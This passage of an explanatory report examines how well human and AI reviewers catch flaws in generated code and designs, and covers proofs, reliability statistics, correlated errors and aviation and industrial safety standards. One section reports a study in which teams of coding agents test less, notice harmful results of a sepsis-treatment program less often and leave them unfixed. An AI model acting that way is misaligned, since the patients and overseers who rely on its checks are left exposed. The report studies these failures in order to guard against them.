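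The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

Suppose a model writes 100 assertions and 10 are wrong. At these rates, programmers would approve about 67 of the 90 correct ones and 5 of the 10 wrong ones. About 7% of the approved assertions would still be wrong, compared with 10% before the review, and the programmers would have rejected about 23 correct ones.

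For a function that matches parentheses, 82% of the programmers caught the wrong assertion and only 18% recognised the correct one, so they were not simply approving everything. For a function that lists the elements two lists have in common, 92% recognised the correct assertion but 10% caught the wrong one, which looked plausible but rejected some correct answers when a list contained duplicates.

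People who caught a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97. Experience, Python skill and previous use of language models did not predict accuracy. In a follow-up, ten other programmers explained their reasoning aloud. They relied on intuition in 12 of 50 judgements, and those 12 included 7 of the 11 mistakes.

This is good evidence that people often can't tell a sound safeguard from a faulty one by reading it. The functions were much smaller than a system design, so the percentages probably don't apply to designs.

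### Defects that give no warning

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code was correct. In others it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, or a silent defect that they didn't catch. The participants readily spotted faulty code when a check failed. They often missed the silent defects, despite feeling highly confident, because they ran general checks that couldn't reveal the problem or because they misread the evidence of it.

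The shop's flaws are silent in this sense, because a single test order succeeds despite them.

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 385 participants had to accept or reject a proposed code change. They accepted wrong changes more often when the code was more complex. Telling them that the change came from an AI or a person had no statistically supported effect.

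### Good explanations, machine reviews and too much code

Engineers often suspect that generated work passes review because it reads well. Kaufman and Murali tested part of this idea by adding written explanations to some of the assertions. Accurate explanations did not improve programmers' judgement. When the explanations left out part of what the assertion checked, programmers were right 54.3% of the time, significantly less often than with accurate explanations. They were also more confident than programmers who saw no explanation (4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99).

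An incomplete explanation can feel helpful while doing harm. The experiment varied how complete the explanations were but not how polished the writing was, so the idea that fluent prose hides flaws in an architecture document is still conjecture.

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, has more direct support. Tufano and colleagues had 29 developers review small programs containing 48 planted issues. When developers started from comments written by GPT-4, they kept 89% of the issues in those comments and mostly looked at the code the comments referred to, whereas developers working alone commented on more varied parts of the code. With GPT-4's comments, developers found more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones, and they saved no time. In a third group of reviews, the researchers supplied comments covering every planted issue, but developers still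 took as long as they did without help because they had to check each comment against the code.

The model is old, and a newer one would probably point out more of the serious issues. But even a good list of comments may draw attention away from issues it omits. For example, if an AI reviewer comments on the names and error messages in the shop's order service, a person who starts from those comments may never ask where the payment token comes from.

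Plenty of evidence shows that people have a lot of generated code to review, but less shows how this affects the quality of their reviews. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, found that agents wrote more than 99% of the saved code in 41% of cases. The agents stopped to ask a clarifying question in only 3% of turns, and users usually discovered errors only by inspecting the output. In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 59% described understanding and reviewing code they had not written as very or extremely demanding. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) builds a theory of how AI affects review from what practitioners have written. It seems likely that reviewers miss more flaws as the amount of generated code grows, but none of these works measured this.

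### Does a label help?

If reviewers overlook flaws because they trust the author too much, telling them that a model wrote the code might make them more careful. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners in which 61% said they require more evidence before approving an AI-written change. If doubts remained, 44% said they would block such a change, compared with 19% for one written by a person.

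Experiments give less reason to rely on AI labels. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. The practitioners looked at the labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer when it was complex, but did not scan it more thoroughly. The researchers did not measure whether the practitioners found more faults.

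Labeling work as AI-generated can also lead people to reject it when it is good. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) describes an experiment in which 111 students and 14 professionals chose between fixes for security flaws. When they learned that a model had written their first choice, some switched to a fix written by a person, regardless of the fixes' technical merit.

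*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 447 Microsoft engineers, nearly all of whom used AI themselves. Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. The researchers varied whether the supposed author was junior or senior and whether they had used AI. The AI label made no detectable difference to the ratings, but engineers rated the same code as better, more readable and more secure when the supposed author was senior. Some engineers initially left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so the researchers required at least one comment. The study measured ratings, not how many of the bugs the engineers found.

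Senior reviewers were about as susceptible to the title as junior ones. This result and Kaufman and Murali's finding about experience are reasons not to expect too much from a senior sign-off rule like the one reported at Amazon. Experience may matter more for architecture, though, because a senior engineer may remember how a similar system failed.

All of these experiments used code. Nobody seems to have published one that measures how many planted flaws people find when they review a generated architecture. In the study by Albuquerque and colleagues, experts rated designs and preferred o3's, but the designs had no planted flaws. Detection rates could be lower for architecture than for code, because a diagram rarely shows the quantities and timing that matter. They could also be higher, because architects can question the designer and often have more than two minutes for a review.

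### An architecture review by Copilot

Models can review designs too. Capilla, Díaz-Pace and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Supporting Quality Architecture Evaluation with LLM Tools*, compared Microsoft's Copilot with students on the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM). In this method, a team writes scenarios that describe an event and how the system must respond. It then looks for three things:

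- **Risks** are decisions that could cause harm if nobody deals with them.
- **Sensitivity points** are decisions that determine whether the system can meet a particular scenario.
- **Trade-offs** are decisions that affect several scenarios, for example by making data safer but slower to read.

Nine teams of six students spent four weeks evaluating a plan to split a large application into microservices for orders, deliveries, payments and other jobs. The researchers discarded two teams' work because it was too poor and gave the other seven reports to Copilot.

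Copilot flagged more scenarios as risky than five of the seven student teams did, and found more trade-offs than six of them. It named six sensitivity points, including backups and the availability of the data layer, for a design whose team had listed none. The researchers concluded that Copilot's results were better and more accurate than the students' in most cases. But the comparison was uneven, because Copilot worked from the students' reports and could add to their findings. Some of its extra trade-offs involved cost and usability, which the students had been told to ignore.

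Two of the researchers, each with more than 20 years' experience, then did the exercise themselves. They listed far fewer risks, and none for reliability or availability. They also dismissed several of the risks Copilot listed, because it flagged a problem in almost every scenario, serious or not.

The severity ratings are hard to compare because the researchers rated the students' risks from 0 to 3 but asked Copilot to rate its own. For one team, slow encryption got a 1 on the students' list and a 3 on Copilot's. Capilla and colleagues conclude that models are better than people at producing possible risks, but not necessarily at evaluating them.

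Copilot's long list could help a reviewer notice what a design leaves out, but someone then has to decide which items matter. Nobody built the system, so the study can't show whether the experts were right to dismiss the disputed risks or missed some real ones.

Other work suggests that models need supervision when they judge architecture. According to Capilla and colleagues, de Oliveira and Mendonça (2025) had ChatGPT-4o assess diagrams from four open-source projects on five qualities. The model only partly succeeded on most of them and needed an expert to check its work. Soliman and Keim (2025) found that GPT's answers to questions about architecture had low precision, particularly on how to achieve a given quality. Both studies used older models. More recently, Hadjichristofi and colleagues found that most models miscounted the parts of their own diagrams more than half the time, which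 is another reason for caution.

### Models that review code

Current models review small programs very well when the task is clear. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), model reviewers accepted 1% of buggy benchmark programs. If 10 of 100 programs were buggy, the study estimates that the models would reject 9.9 of the 10 buggy programs and 3.3 of the 90 correct ones.

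AI reviewers catch bugs less consistently when the intended behaviour isn't clear from the code. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Claude caught five textbook bugs, such as a mistake in the rule for leap years, in every run. The researchers then gave four models code containing five planted bugs that a reviewer could recognise only with knowledge of the field, and provided no specification. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. Using models from different companies did not remove the problem.

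Stricter reviewers can also create more work. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) compared eight models as reviewers of scientific code. The models caught between 31 and 46 of 47 planted defects and rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 changes with no planted defect. Most of these rejections were based on real weaknesses in the code or its tests, so they were not entirely false alarms, but each one still requires another round of review.

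Searching a whole codebase is much harder than judging one change. *PROBE* (2026) asked coding agents to audit entire software projects and compared their reports with bugs the maintainers had fixed. Without special support, the agents found less than 1% of those bugs. With a harness built for the task, the best of ten models found 20.8%. The agents' other findings were generally real bugs, but too many were local errors, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons. This suggests that a model's review may be least reliable for flaws in how parts of a system interact, although *PROBE* did not test architecture separately.

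### When every agent checks only its own part

Adding more agents does not necessarily fix this. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500.

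No program could both keep to the $100,000 budget and catch more than half of the sepsis cases. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating 14 patients and discharging the other 86 costs $99,000, and treating one more would exceed the budget. The agents had to choose between keeping to the budget and catching more cases, and the researchers measured how many cases their programs caught.

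In each team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. With Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, the teams' programs caught fewer cases than single agents' programs did, by 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 and 5 points for two other Claude models.

Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The researchers attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. Mythos Preview teams ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, noticed harmful results less often, and were less likely to try to fix the ones they noticed. After the researchers controlled for these three behaviors, the gap across the models fell to 4 points.

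A team of agents could build the invented shop the same way. Each agent might check that its own service makes three attempts, with nobody assigned to count the 27 database calls that result.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each coder its own reviewer, having the coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when the researchers told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system.

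The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document for the whole system and make one coder responsible for the system's safety, with permission to change any file. This brought the teams' results on the sepsis task back within the range of single agents. The document alone helped a little but did not make the agents test more, so the researchers think it worked by making them more cautious.

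The second task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. The combined remedy worked for every model except Opus 4.6, where it closed only part of the gap. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap on this task, and explained it consistently only for Opus 4.7. All the agents were Claude models, and the researchers tested how teams handled conflicting goals, not load or crashes. The results are strong evidence that extra reviewers can fail to protect a system when none of them is responsible for the whole, but weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary software teams.

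## What high-stakes engineering needs before it relies on a generated design

An infusion pump feeds a drug into a hospital patient's vein. Its maker can't undo an overdose, so it needs convincing evidence that the pump is safe before the first patient uses it. The teams of agents that wrote sepsis programs showed that adding reviewers doesn't necessarily provide such evidence, so engineers have to examine what each kind of check can establish.

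### Six checks and their gaps

In model checking, a program searches every possible sequence of events in a small model of the system for one that breaks a stated rule.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Functional test | The system gave the right results for the inputs tried | Other inputs, heavy load and crashes |
| Load test | The system was fast enough with this traffic on these machines | Other traffic, other machines, and faults during the peak |
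| Fault injection | The system survived the faults that testers caused, at the moments they chose | Faults and combinations that nobody tried |
| Model checking | No sequence of events in the model breaks the rule | Larger systems, and whether the code matches the model |
| Proof | The rule holds in every case, if the assumptions are true | Whether the assumptions are true and the rule is the right one |
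| Staged release | The first users had few visible problems | Rare conditions, and harm done before the rollback |

Model checkers work on small models because the number of possible sequences grows fast. If each order at the invented shop takes three steps, and the steps of different orders can mix in any way, two orders have 20 possible sequences, three have 1,680 and four have 369,600. A small model is still useful, since Yuan and colleagues needed no more than three machines to reproduce almost all the failures they studied. But it won't reveal a queue that causes trouble only when it holds 10,000 requests.

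Software that passes a load test under demanding conditions can still fail under easier ones. If a bridge holds 100 tonnes, engineers can be confident that it will hold 50. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that software lacks this continuity. It fails on particular combinations of events, not when some measurable stress gets too high, so they consider stress tests useful for finding bugs but not for measuring dependability. Microsoft's faulty update, for example, passed load tests on weaker machines but did worse on more powerful ones.

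### Sixteen bugs in systems with proofs

A proof is an appealing safeguard because it covers every case at once. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) tested how much protection proofs give in practice. The study examined IronFleet and Verdi, which use consensus protocols, and Chapar, a key-value store. People wrote all three systems and used machine-checked proofs to establish important properties.

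The researchers read the code, disrupted network and disk operations, and spent more than eight months looking specifically for mistakes in the protocols. They found no protocol mistakes, but they found 16 bugs elsewhere. Eleven were where the proved code meets the network, the disk or the computer's memory, two were in specifications, and three were in the tools that build and check the programs.

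One of Verdi's bugs could destroy data during a crash:

1. The server records each event in a log on disk. After every 1,000 events, it saves a complete copy of its data, called a snapshot, and clears the log.
2. To save a new snapshot, it first emptied the file that held the old one.
3. If the server crashed before it had written the new snapshot, the old data was gone.

The developers had assumed that a crash couldn't interrupt this group of disk operations. The fix is to delete the old snapshot only after the new one is safely on disk.

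Another Verdi bug appeared when a server restarted and the operating system briefly failed to open the snapshot file, for example because too many files were open. The server treated the snapshot as missing and answered clients as if earlier operations had never happened. Three more bugs made a server crash or stop responding only after a machine had fallen about 200, 2,500 or 500,000 requests behind the others. A short functional test would not reach any of these conditions.

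If a client gets no reply and repeats a request, the server should carry it out only once. IronFleet's program did this, but its specification didn't require it. Researchers disabled the protection by changing seven lines of code, and the program still passed every proof check. A payment service built on the altered program could charge a customer twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because their definition of linearizability doesn't include this guarantee. They added a comment to make the limit clear.

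A bug in IronFleet's build tool was more alarming. If the program that searches for proofs crashed, the build tool reported success and produced a working program, even when the code asserted something false. The copy of the proof-search program distributed with IronFleet did crash, because it came with incompatible libraries.

Proofs are still useful. Fonseca and colleagues found 12 protocol bugs in a one-year sample of 555 bug reports from four widely used or mature systems without proofs. They warn against comparing the totals, since those systems are much larger and have many more users than the verified ones, but the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is still impressive. They explain that a mistake in proved code survives only if the specification or the checker has a matching mistake.

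For a generated design, what a proof covers matters as much as having one. AI-GREEMENT's Lean proof, for example, covers a description of its protocol, not the program that ran. Lim makes the same point about Raft, whose core has a formal specification. Lim thinks that programmers would introduce far more bugs without that specification, but that the finished code is only as sound as their own assumptions.

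Engineers can test those assumptions by removing a safeguard and seeing whether the proof fails, a check that would have exposed the gap in IronFleet's specification. They can also run the unproved parts alone while injecting network and disk faults. Tests that Fonseca and colleagues built on these ideas detected 13 of the 16 bugs. An agent that writes proofs could run such tests after every change.

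### The rule of three

If proofs depend on assumptions, engineers might prefer to run the system until they trust it. A short calculation shows how much they can learn this way.

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, and the trials don't affect one another. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n successes, testers can rule out any value of p that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

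(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, often called the rule of three.

Testing looks quite practical for the shop. After 1,000 test orders without a double charge, the true rate could still be 3 in 1,000, which would mean 2,160 double charges an hour at the sale's rate of 200 orders a second. Three million clean orders would lower that upper bound to one in a million, and running them at the same rate would take just over four hours. The results are useful only if the test orders resemble real ones, including the occasional lost reply.

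Reliability is much harder to demonstrate for airliners, where a commonly quoted limit is one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the limit takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one machine or 342 years on a thousand.

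The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also examined the shortcut of fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, engineers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach a one-in-a-billion risk of failure on a ten-hour flight, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

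Systems that act rarely are an exception. If software handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives 1.3 years of testing for the same target, compared with more than a million years at ten inputs a second. But they think few real-time systems qualify, because software that receives fewer inputs usually needs longer to process each one.

Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a clean run should mean to someone with no other evidence. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of lasting another t hours is

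t₀ / (t₀ + t)

An infusion pump that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. If its maker wants an even chance of a million more failure-free hours after only 1,000 hours of testing, nearly all the confidence has to come from sources other than that testing.

A good track record provides less assurance than people might expect. If a development method has succeeded in all of n projects, one estimate of its chance of success in the next is (n + 1) / (n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes. The formula assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software projects. The assumption looks even weaker for language models, because a company may replace the model between projects.

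A fix can introduce a fault that is worse than the old one, and only another long run can provide evidence that it didn't. If a coding agent keeps revising a system, earlier versions' hours of operation are no longer direct evidence about the current version.

In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that faster computers make much longer simulated tests possible, but these tests still leave doubt about whether the simulation is realistic and whether it recognises wrong answers. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit for all software, because what testers can show depends on the system and the evidence available. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Ashmore argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where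 they can, Ashmore warns, a team that merely follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

### When the errors coincide

No single test or proof is enough, so engineers combine several. This works well if the checks miss different things. But a single language model often writes the code, the tests and the review, so the tests and the review may miss the same faults.

Suppose the pump's requirements set a maximum dose of 24 milligrams without saying that the limit is per day. A model interprets it as an hourly limit, writes a program and tests based on that interpretation, and then approves both. The program, tests and review are consistent with one another, but a patient could receive 24 times the permitted dose.

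Engineers met this problem long before language models, in N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most of the versions give. If three versions each fail on one input in a million and their failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail together is about

3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

or three in a trillion. If they all fail on the same inputs, it is still one in a million, more than 300,000 times as high.

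In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and the researchers ran each version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. On some inputs, however, as many as eight failed together, and joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. According to Butler and Finelli, other researchers' experiments confirmed the result.

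Programmers tend to make errors on the same inputs partly because some inputs are harder than others. If one programmer gets a case wrong, it is probably a difficult case, so the next programmer is more likely to get it wrong too.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 23 models in five agent systems. Of the 69 programs they requested, 48 passed the initial tests, and 27 of these never failed on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 115.

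Many of the failing programs made the same geometrical mistake when deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They used the circle that passes through all three points. When the points are almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that would cover them. Programs in all three programming languages made this mistake, so asking for a different language gave little protection.

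Voting among three versions nevertheless cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and Ron and colleagues conclude that the method is useful. But this average overstates the benefit, because a single program that failed 10,469 times accounts for more than half of the 387. Voting corrects for a single bad program but does little about a mistake that many programs share. At the 95th percentile, failures fell only from 429 to 419. The programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the initial tests never failed, so choosing the right agent would have worked better than voting on this task. However, identifying that agent would have required a trusted program to compare the answers with.

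*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a similar pattern using 12 models on 224 small programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. The figure fell to 24% when all five programs came from one model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Most of the models were small or old, and the study excluded the easiest and hardest problems, so the percentages may not apply to today's best models.

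The evidence conflicts on whether better models will make more independent mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that more accurate models agreed on more of their errors on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The two studies measured different things, since two programs can fail the same test with different wrong answers.

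Models that judge other models' work share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, and a higher one among the most accurate judges, even those from different companies. A correlation of 0.21 may sound harmless. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of flaws. If their errors were independent, both would miss 1% of flaws. With this correlation, both miss

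0.1² + 0.21 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.029

or 2.9%, nearly three times as many.

Tests written by a model can also repeat the mistakes in its code. In *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026), tests that models wrote after seeing faulty code caught 14% of the faults, compared with 25% when they wrote the tests first. The study used faults that were hard to find, so the difference is more informative than the low percentages. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that when models saw buggy code, only about 3% of their tests failed on the bug and passed on the corrected version. Even with a description of the intended behaviour, the improved test suites in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) caught at most about 30% of faults in generated code.

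In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), tests written by a model with access to relevant project information caught 69% of 29 real bugs, while the projects' existing human-written tests caught 17%. The comparison favours the model because the existing tests were general, but it still suggests that a model can be a useful tester of code when it has the right context.

A team that relies on generated work should have tests written from the requirements before anyone shows the model the code. It should use a different model for the review, which makes shared errors less likely but doesn't rule them out. It should give most weight to checks that don't depend on a model's assessment, such as the two-mode crash test, which checks the data a program leaves behind. None of these precautions would fix the pump's dose limit if everyone worked from the same ambiguous sentence, so someone who knows the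 drug also has to read the requirement itself.

### What the standards demand

Safety standards list the evidence that developers must produce. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, grades software by the worst effect its failure could have, from level A (a plane crash) to level E (no effect on safety). Developers must document more at the more severe levels. They have to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, review each stage of the work, and control every change. For some of these tasks, someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

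At level A, developers must also show that their tests exercise each condition in every decision and that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a pump may run only if its door is closed, its tube is clear and the dose is below the limit. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough: one in which all the conditions are met, and one for each condition in which only that condition fails. These tests would reveal that the program never checks the door sensor, but they wouldn't reveal a wrong dose limit if the tester made the same mistake as the programmer.

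DO-178C doesn't require developers to prove a failure rate for the software. It also gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as a program's structure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's reason, which is that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini summarized its predecessor, DO-178B, as requiring a very low failure probability, acknowledging that nobody could demonstrate it, and then accepting a weaker kind of evidence. They concede that some people called this summary a caricature.

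IEC 61508, which covers industrial safety systems, attaches numbers to its four safety integrity levels (SILs). For systems that operate continuously, the numbers are limits on dangerous failures per hour. The rule of three shows how long a single machine would have to run without a failure to demonstrate that it meets each limit.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Failure-free hours needed | Years on one machine |
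|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 342 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,425 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,247 |

A company with a thousand identical machines in service could demonstrate SIL 1 in under two weeks and SIL 2 in about four months, if its records are complete and future use resembles past use. SIL 4 would take 34 years. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at SIL 4, but also describes the difficulty of demonstrating such high reliability this way. The standard mostly lists practices for developers to follow more strictly at higher levels. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that its users still didn't agree on how much reliability those practices achieve.

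### Can a standard ignore who wrote the code?

One view is that these standards already suffice for generated software, because a program passes or fails a test regardless of who wrote it. DO-178C's rules for software tools support this view. Developers must qualify a tool, which means showing that it is trustworthy enough for the job, if it replaces a required step and nobody verifies its output. If they fully verify the output, they don't have to trust the tool. On this reading, a language model is an untrusted tool, and an aircraft maker may use it as long as people check its code as thoroughly as they would check a colleague's. The shared errors in Knight and Leveson's experiment also came from people, so the standards already faced that problem before code was generated by language models.

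Much of the required evidence concerns how the software was developed rather than the software itself. A documented review counts as evidence because engineers have decades of experience with what such reviews achieve when people write the code. That experience is poorly recorded, as Littlewood and Strigini complain, and for generated code it hardly exists. Test coverage has the same problem. A person who writes four tests for the pump usually has to think about what each condition is for, while an agent told to reach full coverage may write tests that run every line but only confirm what the code already does.

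Rules on independence are the clearest difficulty. Two agents that run the same model may share nearly everything except their instructions, whereas two engineers have different training and memories. A company could assign the code to one agent and the tests to the other, and formally separate the roles with very little actual independence between them.

Rules for AI inside a product, such as a scanner that uses a model to find tumours, cover models that keep making decisions after the product goes on sale. They don't settle what engineers need before relying on a generated design, because a model that writes a pump's software finishes its work before the pump reaches a hospital, and the pump itself runs ordinary code.

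The first side seems right about direct evidence, such as crash tests, measured response times and proofs with tested assumptions, and the second seems right about evidence that relies on an analogy with human teams. One could therefore reasonably read the standards as allowing a generated design but requiring stricter checks around it. The reviewer and the tester would need to have different sources of error from the author, and nominal separation would not be enough. Another approach, which the UK's Ministry of Defence has used when buying software, is to prescribe fewer practices and have the developer use evidence about the particular system to argue that it is safe enough. That would suit generated software, though someone competent would still have to judge the argument.

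### Asking less of the generated part

A team can also change the design so that they need to prove less about the generated software. For example, the pump's maker could add a separate limiter, a very simple device that stops the flow if it exceeds a safe rate. A patient would then get a dangerous dose only if the controller set an unsafe rate and the limiter also failed.

Suppose a pump's controller commands a dangerous dose at most once in 10,000 hours, and its limiter fails to block at most one in 10,000 of those commands. If the two fail independently, a dangerous dose gets through at most about once in 100 million hours. By the rule of three, showing the controller's rate takes 30,000 hours without a dangerous command, which 100 pumps can complete in less than two weeks, and showing the limiter's rate takes 30,000 successful trials. Testing the complete pump to the same level would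 take 300 million hours.

This works only where a safe fallback exists. A drug pump can stop and sound an alarm, although some patients can't go long without the drug. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. A fly-by-wire aircraft, however, can't switch off its controls in flight.

The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, which tests can't establish at this level of reliability. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours. Two versions could fail together a thousand times as often as independence predicts, and testers would still probably see no joint failure in 100 years. The pump's maker therefore has to argue for independence based on how the pump is designed. There is a good case that a mechanical limiter would fail independently of the software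 if a pharmacist sets it from the drug's own documentation. A second program written by the same model from the same requirements would probably allow the same 24-fold overdose.
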